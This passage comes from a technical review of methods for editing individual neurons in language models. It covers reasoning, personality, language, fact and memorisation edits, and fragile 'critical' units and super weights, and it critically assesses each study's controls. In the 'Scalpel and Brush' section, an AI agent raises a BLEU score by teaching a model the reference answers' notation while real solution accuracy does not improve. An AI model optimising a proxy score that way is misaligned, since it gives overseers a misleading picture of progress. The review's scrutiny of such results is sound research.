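The last four rows contain only two sets of coding problems, because the "+" versions apply stricter tests to the same problems. If each coding problem is counted once, under the standard tests, AdaRAS solved 52 more of the 2,632 problems, a gain of 2 percentage points. The researchers' average gain is about 5 points, but it gives the 23 problems in AIME-24 as much weight as the 1,319 in GSM8K.

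Solving three extra problems could easily be luck. If the edit changed the outcome of exactly three problems and was as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, all three changes would be improvements one time in eight. The rise in all ten scores is better evidence, but only if the researchers did not choose their settings on the test problems.

Dong and colleagues may well have chosen the strength of their edit using the same problems they tested it on. They searched for the best strength between 0.1 and 0.3 and do not name a separate set of problems for the search. Their graphs of accuracy at different strengths use the test problems from AIME-24 and AIME-25, with peaks at 0.3 and 0.4. If several settings each change a few answers at random, the best of them will usually beat the unedited model even if the edit has no real benefit. The gate may have a similar problem. The collection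 AIME-Extend is drawn from covers competitions from 1983 to 2024, and the researchers do not say whether the gate's training samples came from it or whether they removed the 2024 problems. The choice of neurons does not have this weakness, since they excluded the 15 problems they used for it from every test.

Adding offsets to randomly chosen neurons lowered the model's score by three problems on each test, from 11 to 8 on AIME-24 and from 9 to 6 on AIME-25. The choice of neurons therefore seems to matter. But an arbitrary edit can evidently move these scores as much as AdaRAS raised them, and so can a change of prompt. Without the phrase "Let's think step by step", the unedited model solved 7 problems on AIME-24 instead of 11, and 11 on AIME-25 instead of 9.

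The other comparisons also depend on a few problems. Without the gate, the edited model solved 13 and 10 problems instead of 14 and 12. Accuracy peaked at around 50 neurons, and with 2,000 neurons it was about 6 points lower on AIME-24, a difference of only one or two problems. Dong and colleagues nevertheless call this strong evidence that only a few neurons matter for reasoning.

The main results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token, so each problem gets one attempt. On a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained for reasoning, AdaRAS raised the greedy scores from 13 to 15 problems on AIME-24 and from 14 to 17 on AIME-25. The most informative check, reported in an appendix, used the sampling settings that Qwen3's developers recommend and averaged four runs. The gains shrank to 1.1 percentage points on each test, or one more correct answer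 out of 92 attempts on AIME-24 and one more out of 88 on AIME-25. On the larger Qwen3-14B, with greedy decoding, AdaRAS made no difference on AIME-24 and solved one more problem on AIME-25.

AdaRAS may still have a small real benefit. Neurons chosen on AIME also worked on the other benchmarks, including the coding ones, and did slightly better than neurons chosen on each benchmark's own problems. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that the selected neurons reflect something common to successful attempts rather than mathematics in particular. A constant offset would be more likely to affect such a general property than to supply a missing step in a proof.

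### Personality traits

Personality suits offsets better because a trait should affect every answer. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 8B Instruct to express more or less of five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For each trait, they gave the model 1,000 questions, once with a description of a person high in the trait and once with a description of a person low in it. They recorded the activations at the last token before the model began to answer.

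The method selects a neuron if the difference between its two averages is among the largest 0.5 per cent and is more than 0.8 times the neuron's typical variation within each group. The edit then adds a multiple of this difference to strengthen the trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait. It changes about 1,400 neurons across 20 layers. NPTI, an earlier method for editing personality, selects about 21,000 for each direction of a trait.

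Zheng and colleagues argue that their two tests isolate neurons specific to personality, but the second test excludes very little. In the first layer they edited, between 21 and 40 per cent of all neurons passed it, depending on the trait. The selection therefore depends almost entirely on which neurons differ most between the two descriptions. Neither test measures whether a neuron also matters for arithmetic or general knowledge.

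The edit did change the model's manner. Asked about a conflict at work, the model with low agreeableness began its answer with "Ugh, really?", while the model with high agreeableness suggested mediation. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how strongly they expressed the trait and for fluency. These are the averages over the five traits:

| Strength | Share of neurons edited | Trait | Fluency |
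|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 7.32 | 9.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 8.02 | 9.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.5% | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 8.85 | 8.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 8.49 | 5.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 1.0 | 3% | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Stronger edits make the trait clearer in the text until the text starts to lose fluency. At a strength of 1.5, text edited for extraversion scored only 2.67 for fluency, and its trait score also fell. Editing six times as many neurons at a strength of 1.0 hardly raised the trait score but lowered fluency by 1.55 points.

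The researchers also measured how much the model's scores fell on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (TriviaQA). The table gives the average change in percentage points, first for strengthening a trait and then for weakening it.

| Method | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| NPTI | −16.0 / −40.8 | −5.1 / −6.5 |
| DPN-LE | −10.3 / −5.1 | −6.2 / −8.2 |
| DPN-LE, weighted | −7.1 / −5.9 | −4.0 / −5.9 |

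DPN-LE preserved much more mathematical ability than NPTI, especially when weakening a trait, but slightly less general knowledge. The weighted version did better than NPTI on both. It reduces some of the offsets by up to a quarter, so part of its advantage may come from editing less. These results are averages, and the effects varied widely between traits. Strengthening neuroticism with DPN-LE lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18.8 points, while weakening agreeableness raised it by 1.1.

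These losses are hard to compare with the benefits, because Zheng and colleagues seem to have measured the two at different strengths. Their main trait score for DPN-LE is 9.11, close to NPTI's 9.43, but it appears to come from using the best strength for each trait, from 0.8 to 1.5. They measured the losses at 0.8, where the trait score was 8.02. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to the same trait score and measure the losses from each.

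Prompting sometimes worked better than DPN-LE. When Llama was told that it had a certain trait, it scored 8.69 for the trait and 9.83 for fluency. A longer description of the personality raised these scores to 9.35 and 9.90, both higher than in DPN-LE's main result. In Qwen2.5 7B, DPN-LE scored 8.89 for the trait, while the two prompts scored 8.44 and 8.19. DPN-LE did worse than NPTI on a questionnaire that tests how well a model can imitate the answers of particular people. Zheng and colleagues report no trial with random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the damage to mathematics comes from these particular neurons and how much from adding offsets to any 1,400 neurons.

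### Output language

The language of an answer should also stay constant from token to token. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) designed Neural FOXP2 to make Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish when the prompt does not specify a language. They call the units they edit "language neurons", but these are sparse autoencoder features of the running state, not MLP neurons.

The researchers selected features that were more active on Hindi text than on English text with the same meaning. Increasing a feature slightly also had to raise the probability of Hindi tokens relative to English ones. They did the same for Spanish. The edit has two parts:

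new features = old features + λ × (typical shift from English to Hindi) − β × (the part of the old features that points towards English)

The first part is an offset, and the second resembles scaling because the amount it removes depends on how strongly the model leans towards English. The researchers planned to choose both strengths on separate development data, using the largest values that kept task scores and overall predictions close to the original model's.

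Success was measured with a score that combines the probability of tokens in the target language with the output of a language detector. The edits raised the score from 0.10 to 0.78 for Hindi and from 0.11 to 0.78 for Spanish. Editing the same number of random features raised it by only about 0.05. Editing the wrong layers raised the Hindi score to 0.28, so the choice of layers also matters. Telling the model to answer in Hindi raised the score only to 0.38, which is surprisingly low for an explicit instruction and makes the score hard to interpret.

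The Hindi edit raised the probability of Spanish by only 0.03, which is evidence that it does more than suppress English. The combined score on other tasks fell by 0.01. This supports the claim that the edit preserves ability, but not the abstract's broader claim that it improves translation, question answering, inference and summarisation.

Saha and colleagues take the token probabilities from the first three tokens of an answer because they think a model chooses its language early. The model could still switch from Hindi to English later, or continue in poor Hindi. The researchers acknowledge that their score does not measure the quality of the language. They also recommend testing for possible side effects, including worse English, an unnatural level of formality and weaker safety behaviour.

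### What remains untested with gradients

AdaRAS and DPN-LE select neurons by average activation rather than by gradients. Zhao and colleagues did not test this kind of edit with their gradients, and their 2025 paper lists adjusting neurons to improve a whole skill as unexplored. They planned to study the trade-off between the precision and strength of edits first, then apply the results to correcting facts and reducing bias.

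The main obstacle is that slopes vary between prompts, which a fixed offset ignores. Scaling could avoid part of this problem. Because NeurGrad accounts for the activation's sign, a positive estimate for the right answer means that increasing the activation's magnitude without changing its sign should help. If a neuron has a positive estimate on nearly every training question, scaling it up might therefore improve the skill, whereas an offset could still help on some questions and hurt on others.

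To test this idea, researchers would choose the neurons and the factor on training questions, then measure accuracy on new ones. They would also need to compare the results with those from several random sets of neurons and, for the same reason as with the gradient probes, from a version that adjusts only the logits of the possible answers.

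## Trials of rewriting neurons' weights

A weight edit stays in the stored model and affects every later text, unlike a runtime edit. An editor can change a neuron's input weights, which determine when it is active, or its output vector, which determines what it adds to the running state.

The simplest weight edit has the same effect as runtime scaling. If *k* is the factor, then

a × (k × v) = (k × a) × v

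Doubling a neuron's output vector has the same effect as doubling its activation on every text, and setting the output vector to zero switches the neuron off permanently. The effect of rescaling the input weights is less predictable. In a gated neuron, doubling the weights for the linear value doubles the activation, but doubling the weights for the gate does not. For example, if the gate value g rises from 2 to 4, Swish(g) more than doubles, from 1.76 to 3.93.

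An editor can also add a new vector *d* to the output vector:

a × (v + d) = a × v + a × d

The extra term is a steering vector whose strength depends on the neuron's activation. The term is zero wherever the activation is zero, so the edit takes effect only where the neuron is active.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose the running state has only two numbers, which are also the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". Before the last MLP layer, the state is (3, 1) after "The capital of France is" and (1, 2) after "The capital of Italy is". The layer has one ReLU neuron with input weights (1, −1) and output vector (1, 0). On the France sentence, its activation is 3 − 1 = 2, so it adds (2, 0) and the state becomes (5, 1). On the Italy sentence, the weighted sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the state stays at (1, 2).

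| Edit | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) Paris | (1, 2) Rome |
| Output vector doubled to (2, 0) | (7, 1) Paris | (1, 2) Rome |
| Output vector changed to (−1, 2) | (1, 5) Rome | (1, 2) Rome |
| Input weights changed to (1, 1) | (7, 1) Paris | (4, 2) Paris |
| Runtime offset of 2 | (7, 1) Paris | (3, 2) Paris |

Changing the output vector to (−1, 2) makes the model name a different capital for France without affecting the Italian sentence. The last two edits do affect the Italian sentence, because they make the neuron active on it.

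However, an output-vector edit applies wherever the neuron fires, including texts the editor never considered. If the state after "The Eiffel Tower is in" is (4, 1), the neuron's activation is 3. The edited neuron then changes the state to (1, 7), and the model predicts "Rome". The activations of real gated neurons are also rarely exactly zero, so the edit usually has some small effect on other texts.

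### Knowledge neurons

Attempts to edit facts through single neurons began with BERT. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave the model sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is", and used integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the probability of the right answer. They tested several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings, about four per fact. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent.

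The researchers then tried to replace facts by editing the neurons' output vectors:

new output vector = old output vector − t + 8 × t′

Here t and t′ are BERT's stored vectors for the old and new answers. The trial covered ten facts of each of 34 types, 340 in all. The new answer became the model's top prediction for 34.4 per cent of them, or about 117. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

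The comparison with random neurons is weaker than it looks. The edit adds (−t + 8 × t′) multiplied by the neuron's activation, and most of BERT's neurons have activations near zero on any given text. Editing a random neuron therefore adds almost nothing, whether or not the neuron is related to the fact. A fairer control would apply the same formula to unrelated neurons that are equally active on the prompt.

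In a second trial, Dai and colleagues erased whole types of fact by zeroing the output vectors of 20 neurons. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity by 107 per cent on those facts and by 1 per cent on other types of fact. Erasing places of work raised it by 141 per cent on those facts, but also by 10 per cent on other types.

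The original method has not worked well on newer models. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, applied it to GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the edited models gave the new answer less often than the unedited ones. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the selection to gated neurons by taking gradients with respect to the linear value. They made each question multiple-choice, so that even long answers became a single letter, and gave less weight to neurons that scored highly on many questions. They also removed neurons that appeared for more than 30 per cent of the questions. Some of these neurons simply promoted option letters such as "B".

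In Llama 2 7B, doubling or zeroing the remaining 12 to 17 neurons per question changed whether the answer was right in 12.6 to 24.8 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.3 per cent for random neurons. These percentages include changes in both directions, so they measure influence, not improvement. Chen and colleagues made the edits at runtime, but an editor could make them permanent by rescaling the neurons' output vectors. The neurons were also fairly specific. Doubling them changed the probability of the right answer 4.4 times as much on the question itself as on questions from other school subjects. The ratio was only 2.8 when the common neurons were not removed.

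### Two objections

Hase and colleagues found that the apparent location of a fact does not predict where an edit will work, which is awkward for this whole line of research. This is partly because edits work at almost every layer. They mainly used ROME, a method that inserts a fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP layer. In GPT-J, ROME achieved 99 per cent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer they tested except the last. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The fact's apparent location never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation in success.

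They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. An example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. GPT-2 XL correctly gives Elon Musk's birthplace as South Africa, and that answer first appears in the running state at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24. The edit seems to have added a new route to an answer instead of correcting the old one.

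Researchers often validate a selection of neurons by editing the chosen location and treating a successful edit as confirmation. Hase and colleagues' argument undermines this method, because if the edit would have worked elsewhere too, its success is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact. They did not test Dai and colleagues' selection of neurons.

Niu, Liu and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024, in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They found that the same editing methods can also change a model's grammatical choices. They argue that the MLP weights store patterns of language that do not amount to knowledge. On this view, an edit that makes a model write "Rome" after a certain phrase changes a pattern of wording, and the model may not draw any of the conclusions that would follow if Rome were the capital.

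### Training only the chosen neurons

Pan and colleagues' own method, FiNE, replaces the fixed formula with training. It scores each neuron by how much it directly adds to the logit of the old answer:

score = activation × (output vector · the answer token's row in the final matrix)

FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact and leaves out the last few layers, because editing them made the model's text repetitive. It then uses gradient descent to learn what to add to each neuron's output vector. The training rewards the new answer and penalises changes to the model's other predictions within the prompt. In Llama 2 7B this changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

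The researchers repeated the training with randomly chosen neurons. Each cell in the table shows the percentage for the selected neurons, then for the random ones.

| Model | States the new fact | Also does so when the subject has another name | Keeps other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 / 85.6 | 90.6 / 60.8 | 84.2 / 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.9 / 98.9 | 89.8 / 73.9 | 92.6 / 89.4 |
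| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 89.6 / 79.0 | 90.5 / 84.1 |

In both Llama models, training could insert the fact through almost any neurons. This makes sense, because the additions contain tens of thousands of adjustable numbers and have to produce only one short answer. Training can also make up for a weakly active neuron by learning a larger addition, which the fixed formula could not do. The selected neurons had a clear advantage, of 11 to 30 points, only when the question used another name for the subject, which the training had not covered. This gap is the best evidence in this experiment that the selection found something relevant.

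The results also give Niu and colleagues' objection some support. On questions about facts that should logically change along with the edited one, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose only from 26.1 to 28.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. It improved more on questions that required reasoning with the new fact, from 26.2 to 41.5 per cent.

The selected neurons seem to represent words more than facts. To change the actor Pooja Hegde's citizenship from India to Terengganu in GPT-J, FiNE selected neurons that promote tokens such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "Gujarat". Editing these neurons might also change the citizenship of other Indian actors. The tests could hardly have detected this, because fewer than 1 per cent of the questions about unrelated facts concerned a different subject.

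### Output Vector Editing

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edited neurons to stop models from reproducing passages of their training data. They worked mainly with OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They picked 6,831 sentences out of ten million that the model seemed likely to have memorised, but it closely reproduced only 634 of them when it had to write the next 20 tokens on its own.

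Each edit targets one token of the memorised passage. The method chooses up to five MLP layers whose output most strongly favours that token, then the five neurons in each of those layers whose contributions are closest to the running state after the layer. It keeps a neuron only if the target is among the 50 tokens that its output vector raises most or the 50 that it lowers most.

The next step is to calculate a new output vector for each neuron. Let *u* be the target token's vector in the final matrix, so that u · v is the neuron's direct effect on the target's logit per unit of activation. For a neuron with a positive activation and a positive effect, the method requests a new effect 20 times as large in the opposite direction. Ideally, the effects on all other tokens would stay the same. An exact solution does not generally exist, because the output vector has only 4,096 numbers and the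 vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The method therefore uses least squares, which finds the change with the smallest total squared error over the whole vocabulary:

change in v = δ × (UUᵀ)⁻¹u

Here δ is the requested change in u · v, and the columns of U are the vectors of all the tokens. The calculation needs no gradients, but it achieves only a fraction *c* of the requested change, which depends on the token. Suppose the neuron's effect is 0.5, so the requested effect is −10 and δ is −10.5. If *c* is 0.2, the effect changes by −2.1 and ends at −1.6. If *c* is 0.04, it changes by only −0.42 and ends at 0.08, so the neuron still promotes the token. In this example, the sign reverses only if *c* is above 1/21, or about 0.048. In the experiments, all 28 passages with a typical fraction below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43 per cent of those at 0.2 or above.

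To account for this, a refined version of the method scores every suitable token in the passage by the expected suppression relative to the size of the weight change. It edits at the highest-scoring one, then scores the rest again. It stops after a fixed number of updates, each of which changes one output vector.

To test whether a passage was gone, the researchers generated 21 continuations for each opening, using several methods of choosing tokens. They counted the passage as recoverable if any continuation closely matched it. REVS, listed in the table, is an earlier method that edits output vectors until the target token falls to a chosen rank.

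| Edit to OLMo-7B | Average updates | Still the model's default continuation | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one token | 2.8 | 41.0% | 63.6% |
| Up to 5 updates | 5.0 | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Up to 20 updates | 19.4 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| REVS | 376.0 | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Same neurons as with 5 updates, but zeroed | 5.0 | 49.8% | 71.9% |
| Random neurons, up to 5 updates | 5.0 | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Rewriting the output vectors worked much better than zeroing them, since zeroing only removes a neuron's support for the token, while rewriting makes the neuron suppress it. The comparison with random neurons has the same weakness as in BERT. Each edit is proportional to the neuron's existing effect on the token, which is small for most neurons, so the edits to random neurons were probably much smaller. Some of the success may also come from tuning, because the researchers had used 240 of the 634 passages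 to develop the method.

With the same settings, Output Vector Editing did worse on other models. With up to five updates, 57.7 per cent of passages remained recoverable in Llama 2 7B and 90.2 per cent in the smaller OLMo-1B. REVS left 14.0 per cent recoverable in Llama 2 7B and 36.1 per cent in OLMo-1B. However, REVS also lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on general questions by 8.8 points, while Output Vector Editing barely changed it.

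Hakimi and colleagues checked for side effects at three levels, restoring the original weights after each passage:

- **The same tokens elsewhere.** They collected other texts in which the model had correctly predicted one of the edited tokens. With up to five updates, 19.3 per cent of these predictions became wrong, and with 20 updates 53.3 per cent did. For REVS the figure was 4.1 per cent.
- **Random texts.** The probabilities of the next token hardly changed.
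- **General ability.** With up to five updates, accuracy on three standard tests changed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The edits appeared almost harmless in general tests, but after one of them the model could no longer complete the name of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The probability of "de" after "Mishcon" fell from about 93 per cent to practically zero.

A company might have to remove many passages from the same model, so the researchers also applied 100 edits in a row without restoring the weights. They did this three times, with the same passages in a different order each time. The original model had a perplexity of 16.6 on Wikipedia text.

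| Edit | Recoverable after 100 edits | Perplexity in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 updates each | 3.7% | 18.1, 124.2, 66.1 |
| Up to 20 updates each | 0.3% | 24.7, 764.0, 26.5 |
| REVS | 26.0% | 19.1, 19.2, 17.8 |

After 50 edits of up to five updates each, perplexity had risen by only 1.3 on average, so most of the damage came in the second half of the edits. Accuracy on general questions eventually fell by 15.3 points. The number of updates was a poor guide to how much the weights changed. REVS made many more updates than Output Vector Editing, but Output Vector Editing changed the weights about four times as much in total.

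The rule that sets the request may be partly responsible. Each request is based on the neuron's current effect, so repeated edits to the same neuron and token would grow rapidly. In the example above, the first edit changed the neuron's effect on the token from 0.5 to −1.6. In a second edit for the same token, the request would be −32 and the resulting effect about −7.7. It is unclear how often such repeated edits happened. Limiting the total change to each output vector would be a simple way to test this explanation.

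### An AI agent edits a small model

Researchers have also let AI agents decide which weights to change. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model edited 64 output vectors in each of two layers of a small model. The small model stopped repeating itself endlessly, and its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The experiment did not compare these edits with random ones.

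Koltcov and colleagues added such comparisons. They gave an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and asked it to raise the model's score on differential equations while changing at most 131,072 weights. The score was BLEU, which measures how closely the written answer matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In three separate runs, the agent found three different edits:

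- 64 output vectors in layers 15 and 19, chosen by the size of their gradients and trained by gradient descent
- two rows of the matrix that converts tokens into vectors and, in this model, also produces the logits, with no change to any MLP neuron
- 85 output vectors in the last layer, which the agent changed without gradient descent

For the third edit, the agent trained a classifier on the neurons' activations to detect when the model was about to choose whether to write a brace in a formula. The agent then added the same direction to each of the 85 neurons' output vectors, scaled by that neuron's weight in the classifier. The additions sum to a steering vector that is strong only when the classifier detects such a moment.

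All three edits raised the score, which rose on second-order equations from 0.461 to between 0.551 and 0.590. When the researchers edited random neurons in the same layers as the first edit, with changes of the same size, the score stayed between 0.463 and 0.468. When they kept the agent's neurons but replaced its changes with random ones of equal size, the score was 0.457. The content of the edit clearly mattered. But the researchers didn't try training changes to randomly chosen neurons, and FiNE's results suggest that this could have worked too.

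The improvement was only in notation. The agent had taught the model to write formulas in the style of the reference answers, for example by always putting braces around subscripts. The researchers had a program substitute each answer into its equation to check whether it was a solution, regardless of how the model had written it. The agent did not see the results of these checks. On new second-order equations, the original model solved 81 per cent and the edited versions between 76 and 83 per cent. Making the first edit 1.5 times as strong gave a BLEU score of 0.542, still above the original model's, but reduced the share of correct solutions from 88 to 40 per cent.

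The agent did improve the model's answers on a second task, recognising seven emotions in online comments. The score was macro-F1, which falls when emotions are missed or wrongly assigned and is 1 for perfect answers. It rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451 on new comments. Forcing the model to answer with one of the seven emotions left the score at 0.101, and random changes of the same size gave 0.103, so the gain came from choosing better answers.

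The three edits again changed different parts of the model. One changed the output vectors of 384 neurons in the last layer, and the other two changed rows of the final matrix. In all three, the agent wrote a probe (a classifier trained on the model's internal values) into the weights. The researchers got a similar score of 0.424 by putting an ordinary regression into the rows the agent had chosen. The model already contained usable information about emotions but was not using it well in its answers, and the edits connected that information to its output.

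### When a successful edit supports a claim about location

The emotion experiment shows why training is a poor test of where a skill is located. Training writes new content into a neuron, which can create a pathway the model never used before. Zeroing or rescaling a neuron's output vector adds no new content, so an effect on the skill is better evidence that the neuron already contributed to it. Even then, the skill may also depend on many other neurons.

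Showing that a trained edit has found neurons that already held a skill requires a comparison. If researchers improve grammar by training 50 selected neurons, they should give the same training to several other sets of 50 in the same layers, with similar activity on the training texts and the same limit on the size of the change. If training the other sets improves grammar equally well, the result shows that editing the selected neurons can improve grammar, but not that the skill was there before. An advantage for the selected neurons on sentence types absent from the training would be more persuasive, as with the alternative names in FiNE. The advantage would also have to be specific to grammar, because some neurons may be easier to train for any task.

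## Measuring the side effects of neuron edits

An edit can improve its target skill wherever that skill is located, but it may also unintentionally change other behaviour. These side effects have several common causes.

### Why edits spill over

Many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text, and editing one affects all of them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarises earlier research on neurons for particular relations, such as a person's birthplace. In that research, different relations shared neurons, and deactivating the neurons for one relation could affect others.

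An edit can also spread through the layers above it, because they all read the same running state. Before a layer reads the state, a normalisation step divides it by its length. Suppose the state is (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an edited neuron adds 12 to the third number, the length becomes 13 and the normalised state becomes (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The edit did not change the first two numbers in the state, but the next layer receives them at less than 40 per cent of their former size.

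Large edits can push activations outside their range in training. A neuron in a later layer that normally stays near zero may then become strongly active, and tests with small edits do not reveal this.

Finally, edits add up. If each edit adds a vector of length 1 to the running state, the combined vector from a hundred edits has a length of about 10 when their directions are unrelated, and 100 when they all point the same way.

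### Critical neurons

The most extreme side effect is the loss of all language ability. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of units whose removal would cause this loss. They added random noise to the input token embeddings 100 times and scored each unit by the average size of the change in its activation. They then set the highest-scoring units to zero, adding one at a time, until perplexity on a 30-token passage had risen at least tenfold.

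Each model needed only 3 to 45 units. The table shows perplexity on a larger collection of Wikipedia articles for five of the models.

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

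The rise in perplexity of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" occurred in Gemma 7B, although the abstract links it to a model with 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 72B, perplexity rose by a little over three orders of magnitude. A model that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. A much higher value means that the model is confidently wrong, not that it has lost more ability. Still, models did collapse after losing their critical units. Three with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks and wrote strings of backslashes or garbled characters.

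Qin and colleagues never define "neuron", and it is unclear what they count as one. They mention over 1.1 billion neurons in a model of about 70 billion parameters, whereas Llama 2 70B has about 2.3 million MLP neurons. Their percentage for Llama 3 8B implies about 226 million neurons. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition that includes rows or columns of the attention matrices as well as the MLP matrices, but finds only 1,245,184 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has layers of the same size. Counting each of these again for every token of the 30-token passage would give about 37 million. Qin and colleagues' conference slides describe the critical neurons as a share of "total parameters", but five parameters out of eight billion is a far smaller share than the one they report.

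They locate most of the critical units in the MLP's output matrix. If a unit's activation is one of the numbers this matrix outputs, then every neuron in the layer contributes to it. Zeroing the unit would then differ from switching off a single MLP neuron.

Testing the four critical units in Llama 3.2 1B one at a time would have missed the damage caused by removing them all. The researchers tried every combination. Removing any one unit raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

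They also scaled the seven critical units in Llama 3.3 70B by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.85 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| −5 | 189 |

A straight line through the perplexities at 1 and 0.8 would predict a perplexity of 5.44 with the units switched off. The curve is almost flat near the normal activations, which may be why the researchers failed to find the critical units using gradients. When they ranked units by gradient and zeroed up to 1,000 of them, perplexity rose only modestly.

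### Super weights and massive activations

Earlier work found similar fragility in single weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing one parameter can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Such a parameter, called a super weight, is typically one entry in the MLP's output matrix, and so one number in a single neuron's output vector.

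Super weights help produce massive activations, which are values in the running state that can be several orders of magnitude larger than the others. They usually occur on the first token of a text or on other tokens with little meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly within one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this emergence to one entry in the input to a feed-forward layer. Once that entry passes a certain value, the layer's output contains massive activations.

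Normalisation helps to explain why a few such values matter so much. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), when a token's state has massive activations, normalisation turns it into a sparse and almost constant vector. This lets attention heads direct much of their attention to that token, which is called an attention sink. A massive value dominates the size of the state whether it is positive or negative. If Qin and colleagues' critical units hold these massive activations, this could explain why reversing their sign did far less damage than removing them.

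The researchers did not test that explanation, but their search would tend to find such entries, since units with large activations also usually change more when the input is noisy. They argue that the critical units are not just outliers in scale, and their evidence is that the collapse was almost identical at three levels of numerical precision. This is good evidence that rounding errors did not cause the collapse, but it does not show that the activations are of normal size.

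Subramanian and colleagues zeroed between one and six published super weights in each of five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In five other models, they zeroed the two weights with the largest values, which made no measurable difference. They conclude that the effect does not extend to all models. However, a weight's size may be a poor guide to its importance. Qin and colleagues found critical units in versions of three of the unaffected models.

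The rarity of such units depends on the definition and the search method, as these results for Llama models with eight billion parameters show:

| Study | Unit | Total in the model | Removed to cause collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Not defined | About 226 million (implied) | 5 |
| Ji and colleagues | A row or column of a matrix | 1,245,184 | 90 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | A single weight | About 8 billion | 3 |

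Ji and colleagues call their 90 units "keystone neurons". They looked for units with large average activations on each of four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages. In nearly all of the models they tested, keystone neurons made up less than 0.2 per cent of the total, and sets found with different prompts overlapped by 74 to 97 per cent on average. Replacing these neurons' activations with their average over a response (mean ablation) caused the same collapse as zeroing them.

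An edit to 50 randomly chosen units would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of including one of the 90. The risk is greater for methods that choose neurons by activation size, or by differences in activation, because they tend to select this kind of unit. Mixture-of-experts models may need similar care, because *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small number of experts that are pivotal to the model's computation.

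The evidence on whether to train such units is mixed. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only super weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on school science questions fell from 60.7 per cent to about 25 per cent, which is chance level. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent, although they tried only one random set. Ji and colleagues, however, report that training only keystone neurons improved mathematics more than training the whole model. They trained whole rows or columns rather than individual weights, which may explain the difference.

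### Comparing what two models write

Benchmarks can only detect the changes that their designers thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a method that looks for differences without a list of expected ones. It compares the original and the edited model in five steps:

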